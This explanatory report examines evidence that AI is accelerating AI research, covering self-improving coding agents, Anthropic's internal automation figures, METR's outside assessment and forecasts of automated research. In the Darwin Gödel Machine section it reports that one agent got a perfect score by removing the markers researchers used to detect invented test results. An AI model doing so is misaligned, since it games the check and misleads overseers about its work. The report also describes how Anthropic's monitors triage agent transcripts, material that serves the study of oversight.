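AI systems now write most of the code at Anthropic and run many of its experiments, but people still choose the research problems and decide which results to trust. An outside assessment in November 2026 estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main cause. This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but it is far from a closed loop. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's measurements of itself, and the company keeps its most informative data private.

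### Systems that improve part of themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, is a programming system that rewrites some of its own code. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but this system only tests its changes and doesn't have to prove that they are improvements. It works as follows:

1. The system starts with one coding agent, which is a language model plus the software that gives the model tools and instructions.
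2. It picks an agent from its archive, with a preference for agents that score well and have few descendants.
3. That agent looks at a task it failed and rewrites its own tools or instructions.
4. The new version attempts a set of programming problems. If it still works, it joins the archive, and the system returns to step 2.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of its test problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports, up from 20 percent at the start. It had better tools for viewing and editing files, and it compared several solutions before choosing one. The language model, the tests and the rule for picking agents stayed the same.

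Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which only the original agent made changes. The best agent from that version reached about 39 percent. Nearly two-thirds of the gain therefore came from trying many changes and keeping the good ones, and the rest from agents that had become better at improving agents. In another experiment, the researchers tried to produce agents that didn't invent test results. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect invented results.

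AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves programs. Users supply a program and an automatic way to score it, Gemini models propose changes, and the system builds on the versions with the best scores. It found a way to schedule jobs that freed 0.7 percent of Google's computing power worldwide. It also made one calculation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which cut the training time by 1 percent.

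Gemini thus helped train later versions of itself, so a software loop existed in 2025, but it was very weak. The two figures imply that the calculation took up only about 5 percent of the training time, so speeding it up could not have saved more than that. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring program.

Zhang and colleagues' "hyperagents", built in 2026, can rewrite the procedure that decides what to change, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not. They also improved at tasks outside programming, such as grading mathematical proofs, though the underlying language model still didn't change.

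The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent edit the program that trains a small language model, with five minutes for each trial. Over about two days in March 2026, it tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these changes cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, although Karpathy had already tuned the program by hand. The agent was far more capable than the model it trained, so its discoveries didn't make the agent itself better.

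### What the companies report

Inside an AI company, the same kind of work can contribute to the next large model. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In one case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little guidance, and Claude found the setting that caused the crashes in about two hours. The company says this would normally take two to three days.

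Anthropic gives every new model the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

This is good evidence that Claude beats people at a narrow task with a clear score. But it doesn't mean Anthropic can train Claude 52 times as fast. The test code evidently left a lot of room for improvement, while a company that spends heavily on large training runs has already removed much of the waste from them.

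In a more ambitious project, a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If these were 60 and 80 points, recovering a quarter of the gap would mean reaching 65. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in a week, and the agents recovered 97 percent.

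The agents designed all their own experiments, shared their findings and used about $18,000 of computing. Their comparison with the two people was unequal, though, because the agents worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. When Anthropic tried the agents' method on models of the size it sells, it didn't transfer cleanly. The agents had therefore found a method that scored well on a small version of the problem, which is less valuable than one that works in production.

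Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in an investigation. Its staff collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and asked various models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. These figures show improvement from one model to the next, but they don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments at which the researchers had gone wrong.

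In September 2026 the company tried to measure the whole of its research at once. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies regularly publish how much of their research AI performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic calculated its own figure:

1. It drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into categories.
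2. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
3. A separate copy of Claude rated the tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises.

By August, Claude was leading about 26 percent of the work in this sense, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

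The rise is too large to dismiss, but the exact share is uncertain. Claude rated its own contribution, and the list of tasks reflects what people chose to do after AI had made some kinds of work easier. An average over thousands of tasks can also hide the importance of a few decisions, such as which design to use for the next large model.

Supervised AI agents can also get very little human attention. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for a closer look and passes only the 50 or so most urgent to people.

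In October 2025, OpenAI publicly set a target of building an automated research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it published a report on its progress towards self-improving AI, which Help Net Security described as a milestone. There is no agreed test for whether a system has reached the level of an intern. A system at that level would automate a good deal of research labour, but self-improvement would still depend on people to choose the problems, as they do for interns.

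### Why code volume overstates progress

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but the company would never have spent that long on them, so Anthropic didn't gain four years of progress.

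Even useful code is only one part of research. In a note from METR (2026), the researcher Thomas Kwa estimates how much an eightfold rise in code would increase a researcher's total output. Suppose that output depends on code, C, and on all other work, N, as follows:

output = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI. If β is one half and code output rises eightfold, total output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

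The answer is sensitive to both inputs. If half the new lines were padding, useful code would have increased fourfold and total output would only double. If coding had taken up a quarter of researchers' time, the original eightfold increase would multiply output by about 1.7.

Under this formula, extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Suppose instead that each project needs fixed amounts of both, and that coding used to take half of researchers' time. Even if coding now took no time, they could do only twice as much of everything else, so they could use at most twice as much code. If they were producing eight times as much, they would be wasting most of it.

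Kwa argues that if the new lines of code are as good and as concise as the old ones, every standard model gives an uplift from coding agents above 2x. Others at METR disagree. One commenter on Kwa's note says their team can test more product ideas now that code is easier to produce, but finds good ones about as often as before.

Researchers may misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR experiment in early 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers about 20 percent slower, although the programmers believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. METR began a new experiment with better tools that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that many programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do any tasks without AI. Those programmers probably gain the most from AI, so the new data likely understate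 its benefit.

Anthropic's staff surveys have had problems too. In its February 2026 risk report, the company cited one as evidence that its current model could not automate research. METR (2026) reviewed that report and criticised the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

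### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A better approach is to measure how fast the models improve. METR did this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the data covered unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

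The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score for each model. Even if two models took different tests, the index can compare them through other models that share a few tests with each, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never met. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Anthropic's version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal.

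To look for acceleration, METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before. Its central estimate is that the recent pace is 1.9 times the earlier one. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that redraws METR's graph, gives the recent pace as about 29 points a year. Together, these figures imply an earlier pace of about 15 points a year.

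| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| dprkay's alternative | 1.63, plus a one-time jump |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. These analyses differ partly in what they assume about task difficulty, which matters because a point on the index has no natural size. Suppose a new model solves ten tasks that the last one couldn't. A small improvement could be enough if those tasks are all about equally hard, but the model must have improved much more if they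 range from hard to extremely hard.

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. If so, its recent progress was slower than it looked, and some of the acceleration is measurement error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The graph could also show a single jump instead of a lasting change of pace. dprkay suspects that the first Mythos model was a large step up and that progress then sped up moderately because staff were using it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump with no later change of pace. That is hard to believe once the internal models are included, because they continue the faster trend and raise the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.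 Even in dprkay's alternative, progress is 1.63 times as fast as before, so the dispute is mostly about the size of the acceleration.

Other data also suggest acceleration, but an uneven one. Epoch AI compared steady trends with several kinds of accelerating ones and found acceleration on three measures of AI ability, concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", whose results a computer or a language model can grade. Developers can train models directly on such tasks, so AI may be improving faster on them than it is in general.

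### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that is right and Anthropic now progresses 1.9 times as fast as before, it would progress about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. AI would then be multiplying its pace by about 1.6.

METR reached this guess partly because it is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest. Another told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI's help they now try far more of them. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

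In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. This looks inconsistent with models that improve only twice as fast, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two figures fit together. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

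1. Software is only one part of effective compute, so if better software alone doubled the overall pace, software progress must have more than doubled. Cotra puts it at roughly 2 to 3 times the old rate, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
2. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times the labour. A range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9.
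3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the company hires people no faster than before. AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace, so the uplift today may be about 10.

The argument explains well why a researcher can feel much faster while the company's models improve only somewhat faster. It supports the figure of 12 less well, because small changes in its assumptions change the result a lot. If computing accounted for two-thirds of research input, as its share of costs suggests, step 2 would mean cubing the figures, which gives 8 to 27. If the true acceleration is 1.4 and software supplied half of the earlier progress, steps 1 and 2 give only about 3. METR treated the polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

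Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check METR's full reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed this evidence to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models.

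This leaves the public with METR's judgment and one index. The judgment deserves some weight, because METR saw more internal data than any previous outside evaluator has described seeing, and Anthropic did not control its conclusions. But METR's staff did not all agree, and Anthropic chose which of their requests for data to grant. Midway through the evaluation, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety research and work on capabilities.

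*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but the evidence for this is in material that Anthropic removed. METR also says that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

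### Where people still do better

The work that is hard to automate is mostly work that a computer can't easily score. METR tested some of it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), an update that extended its earlier measurements of time horizons. Those measurements had started to run out of sufficiently hard tasks. In March 2024 the best Claude model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take about 12 hours, and METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed at least 16.

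The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. But models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

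The failure to design tests matters for self-improvement because developers need new tests to find out whether a new model is better. A system that can't devise good ones still depends on people for part of the process. The result doesn't rule out that a model could write a useful test if a researcher supplied the idea and corrected the first attempts.

A similar weakness appeared in "shadow evaluations", in which AI systems tried to answer research questions that human researchers had worked on themselves. Those researchers judged the answers and rejected them. They may have preferred their own approach, but they also knew the subject well enough to notice errors that an automatic check would miss. In Anthropic's safety project, by contrast, the agents had a score to raise, and they raised it much further than the project's human researchers did.

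Anthropic offers two replies to the objection that judgment is the part that matters. One is that progress can speed up even if Claude never acquires good research judgment, because people can spend nearly all their time choosing directions while Claude does the rest. This is true, but the speed-up is then limited by how fast people can choose good directions and check Claude's work.

The other reply is that judgment may be an ability that models lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. The rise from 51 to 64 percent in choosing next steps supports this a little. But those steps came from investigations already under way, and deciding which investigation to begin is harder.

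### Anthropic's threshold announcement

On November 10, 2026 Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, announced in a stock-market filing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for automated AI research. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the policy gives two ways to meet it:

- One model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
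- Anthropic observes or expects that a year will bring as much progress as two years did at the earlier rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of this, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic based its claim to have met the threshold on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current models. It was therefore not claiming that Claude could replace its researchers, or that any existing model had doubled the pace by itself. In a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing them. It also judged that the model had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The filing gave no date or size estimate for the expected acceleration.

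Anthropic had been close to the threshold for months. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. It was less certain in the private version of the same report, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't. Cotra argued four days before the announcement that Anthropic had already crossed it.

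A claim of rapid progress in such a filing may attract investors, but the law also punishes companies that fail to warn investors of risks, so a company's lawyers have reason to include a warning early. The changes in wording between versions are more informative. In October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later it added that this had already happened.

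Even with its internal data, Anthropic had trouble recognising the acceleration at the time. Researchers finish the work behind a model before anyone can test it, so test scores arrive late. If the pace is rising, a company that waits for clear evidence will act too late, so Anthropic's policy allows it to act on a forecast. But Anthropic withheld its forecasts for future models, along with other evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether the threshold announcement came too early or too late.

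## How do forecasters calculate a date?

Forecasters choose a quantity that has been growing steadily, decide what level of it would amount to full automation, and calculate when it will reach that level. If the quantity always takes the same time to double, then:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂(level required / level now)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed, which is three for an eightfold increase. The arithmetic is easy, but forecasters usually have to guess at least one of the inputs.

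The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, has published some of the most detailed calculations. It first estimates when AI will reach a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding systems. It then models how long it would take to automate the rest of AI research. Its August 2026 update estimates the date of the first milestone using time horizons, revenue, and how much AI raises programmers' productivity.

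### Extending the time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a horizon:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

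A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

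The doubling time depends on the trend's starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks, and an earlier set gave 165 days for the period since 2023.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how this choice affected a forecast. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March a new model had already reached about 12 hours.

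The forum post *METR Time Horizons* considered whether the doubling of time horizons would slow to once every seven months by the end of 2026, but it apparently didn't. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that horizons still double about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

### Why the tests ran out

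To measure a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. If a model solves nearly everything, its horizon could be slightly longer than the longest tasks or many times longer. The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called this estimate "extremely noisy", as Understanding AI reports.

Adding long tasks takes many hours of skilled work. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its 2026 set that take eight hours or more. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks.

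Errors in the human times have a fairly small effect on the date. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) and found that a plausible systematic error could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would shift the date by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that remains untested.

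Multiplying task length by the same factor may also not always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in time horizons since 2023 came from this easier range, but horizons kept doubling quickly beyond 30 minutes, so it can't explain the whole trend.

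### Which horizon is long enough?

Even with a perfect measurement, forecasters couldn't calculate a date without knowing what horizon an Automated Coder needs. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while real projects depend on colleagues, unwritten knowledge and changing goals. So an AI that can complete a year-long METR-style task might still be unable to replace a team for a year. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon is certain to be enough.

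AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how much forecast dates depend on judgment. Kokotajlo cut the required time horizon from three years to one year, although no experiment had measured what horizon is required.

The table shows how many months it would take to get from a 40-hour horizon to each of three possible requirements, with a year counted as 2,000 working hours.

| Required horizon | Doublings | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 6.4 months | Starting at 3.6 months, each doubling 10% shorter |
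|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.6 | 20 | 36 | 16 |
| 3 years | 7.2 | 26 | 46 | 19 |
| 100 years | 12.3 | 44 | 79 | 26 |

The last column shows what forecasters call superexponential growth. Its doubling times add up to 36 months, after which the horizon is infinite. If growth follows this curve, even people who disagree completely about the requirement will get dates within three years.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project defends this kind of curve in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He argues that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would never drop below 50 percent success, so its horizon would be infinite. If such an AI will exist, steady doubling can't continue until it arrives. Lifland also argues that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks takes many new skills, while someone who can manage a hundred-year project needs few more to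 manage a five-hundred-year one.

This makes it plausible that the curve eventually bends upward, but it doesn't show when. Lifland set the bend mainly by judging how hard various jumps in task length would be, before looking at what his judgments implied. If each doubling took only 1 percent less time than the last, the horizon would take 30 years to become infinite, and the curve would look like ordinary exponential growth for a long time.

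A forecast also depends on how the horizon is defined. People fail more often at longer tasks too, so a forecaster could compare the AI's success rate with people's instead of using a fixed 50 percent threshold. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses a definition that differs from METR's and gets a horizon of more than 800,000 years, though this doesn't mean Claude can do that much work unaided.

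The AI Futures Project relates horizons to effective compute rather than to calendar time, because the inputs to AI progress won't keep growing at the same rate. Lifland notes that companies can't keep multiplying their spending and staff as they have, which would slow the trend, while automated research would speed it up. If effective compute grew half as fast, each doubling of the horizon would take twice as long.

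### Extending uplift

The AI Futures Project now prefers to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group extends uplift minus 1, the added speed. Kokotajlo's central estimates give the following calculation:

1. Uplift in August 2026 was 2, so uplift minus 1 was 1.
2. This quantity doubles every five months.
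3. An Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, so uplift minus 1 has to reach 19.
4. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2 doublings.
5. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift required | Months remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
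| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |
| 2 | 7 months | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 |

The required uplift matters least. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months. This is an advantage over forecasting with time horizons, where plausible requirements can differ by a factor of a hundred. The doubling time matters much more, because the time remaining is proportional to it. The starting point also matters a lot when it is close to 1. Starting from an uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 requires nearly five more doublings, because the added speed is 25 times smaller.

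Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the uplift from METR's second study of programmers, as roughly a lower bound. That study probably understated AI's benefit. At the high end, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4 in April 2026. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated an uplift of 1.7 for all AI research labour.

The estimated doubling time also depends on surveys. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 for a model released in September 2025 and 4 for Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. Uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who felt that uplift was growing more slowly.

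The group argues that exaggeration by staff wouldn't distort the doubling time unless the exaggeration had grown. This is right if staff always exaggerate the added speed by the same factor, because the factor cancels out. But the earlier survey's figure is the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later survey's figure is a different kind of average. METR's 2025 experiment also showed that people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all.

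Later self-reports would give a very different answer. If the true coding uplift were 12, the average from Anthropic's informal October polls, Kokotajlo's other inputs would leave only about four months. But the polls are loose evidence, and using a formula to turn them into a date doesn't make them more reliable.

One reader of the August update objected that making programmers faster is different from not needing them, because however much a tool multiplies a person's work, it produces nothing without that person. AI Futures Project published a forecaster's reply that AI will take over more and more of the coding until it can do all of it, so the amount it speeds up programmers, called uplift, indicates how close it is to that point.

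Both have a point. By Amdahl's formula, an uplift of 20 is possible only if people's remaining tasks used to take no more than a twentieth of the time, so a high uplift shows that little human work is left. But that twentieth could include decisions the project can't continue without. In its full model, the group assumes that AI will automate the last tasks too. The automated share of coding tasks follows an S-shaped curve that passes 100 percent instead of levelling off just below it.

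### Using revenue as a stand-in

The AI Futures Project also estimates the date from the leading AI developer's yearly revenue, because customers pay more for AI that can do more, and companies measure revenue more carefully than productivity. It found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It extends that relationship to guess the leading company's revenue when it achieves an Automated Coder.

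If this required a hundred times the present revenue, it would take two years at tenfold annual growth and nearly three at fivefold. The group expects fivefold to sevenfold annual growth, although Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years. The model links revenue to the index, so it can account for slower construction of data centres or faster research.

But revenue can change for reasons other than ability. A company earns more if it moves chips from research to serving customers, and competition can push prices down even as models improve. One reader pointed out that much of the revenue in 2026 came from trial projects at large companies and from computing deals financed by suppliers. Another noted that a company can sell more of the same AI without getting much closer to replacing programmers. The AI Futures Project accepts several of these problems and gives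 the method less weight than uplift.

### Grading an old scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story of AI progress from 2025 onward. In it, AI approaches full automation of coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at every intellectual task, by the end of that year. Because the story contains many specific predictions, Kokotajlo and colleagues can measure how fast real progress is compared with progress in the story.

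If a test score reaches a certain level 12 months into the AI 2027 scenario but takes 16 months in reality, real progress is 75 percent as fast as the scenario's. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the overall pace at about 65 percent in February 2026. The August update raised that estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, depending on which predictions one counts and how one averages them.

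A forecaster turns a pace into a date by dividing the story's intervals by that pace. The story was published in April 2025, and in it coding automation comes about 21 months after publication and superintelligence about 33 months after.

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the story) | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
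| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |

This assumes that every part of the story slows by the same amount. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, which would delay the later milestones, at least before accounting for automated research. The average also combines measures that progressed at very different rates. In August, uplift, the quantity most relevant to self-improvement, progressed far more slowly than the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the story.

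The predictions graded so far cover a period in which AI contributed modestly to research. A good score on them is therefore little evidence for the most disputed part of the story, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence, which depends on feedback that nobody could yet observe. When the authors published the story, 2027 was their most likely year, but their middle estimates were somewhat later.

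### From automated coding to automated research

Coding is only part of AI research, so the AI Futures Model, the group's computer simulation, has to carry the forecast further. The period between full coding automation and superintelligence is known as takeoff. In simplified form, the model repeats these steps:

1. People and AI systems together supply coding labour.
2. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments researchers can run.
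3. "Research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much progress each experiment brings.
4. Progress makes software more efficient, though improvements get harder to find.
5. More efficient software and additional chips raise effective compute, which makes AI better at coding and research taste.

Once coding is fully automated, research taste and computing power become the main limits on progress. The forecasters estimate that if AI's taste improved from the level of a typical human researcher to that of the best, a company could make about four times as much progress with the same experiments. In the model, research can therefore speed up even when chips are scarce.

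Forecasters have little evidence of how quickly AI's taste improves. The model represents this with a single number, which Lifland set at 2.3, his colleague Brendan Halstead at 2.69 and Kokotajlo at 3. Lifland raised his from 2.1 partly because of work by P-Zero Research, whose early results suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with answers a computer can check. But when METR's staff judged tests that AI had designed, they found none useful, so AI may have good taste only on tasks where it can practise and be scored.

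The August update also changed how the model treats training. Earlier versions, like Jones's growth model, let each discovery improve the AI researchers immediately. The new version simulates the training run of the leading AI system, so many discoveries take effect only in the next one.

This slows takeoff because each model is trained with methods that are out of date by the time it starts work. Suppose the best known methods double in efficiency every month, and each training run takes three months. The methods used to train a model are three months old when it starts work and six months old when its successor replaces it. By then, the best methods are 64 times as efficient as those used to train the model. The change made very fast takeoffs less likely.

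The model also leaves out automated chip design and production, which could speed up a slow takeoff. It assumes that better data arrive in step with better algorithms, and Lifland thinks correcting this would probably delay the dates. The forecasters adjust the output by hand to allow for such problems. Halstead, for example, gave a quarter of his simulated takeoffs a minimum length of six months, in case real research involves unavoidable delays that the model misses. He also cut the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent because he felt it was too high.

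### Agreement in August, surprise in November

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. The same person guessed the inputs for all three, and the group admits that it may have unconsciously chosen numbers that fitted its existing views. The methods also share the same forecasts of computing power and the same assumption that past relationships will continue. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, identifies another shared weakness. No measure of AI ability has units of equal size, so a trend that looks steady on one scale may speed up or slow down on another.

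The agreement soon proved a poor guide. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. They took that assessment to mean that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching that speedup by November had been less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one.

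The new calculations estimate the date of a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI.

| Method | What it extends | Date for the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
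| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research that AI leads | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing benefit of each added point of ability | July or December 2027 |
| Filtered model | Simulations that match a pace of 1.7 | February 2027 |

For the last method, Lifland and colleagues ran the AI Futures Model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs in which AI's contribution in November matched METR's estimate. This is a sensible way to learn from new evidence if the model is roughly right. But so few runs matched that the result depends on combinations of inputs they had thought very unlikely. If the model's structure is wrong, the filter may select extreme inputs only because they offset the error. When the forecasters also required a multiple of 1.2 in May, which implies slower growth since then, they got a later date.

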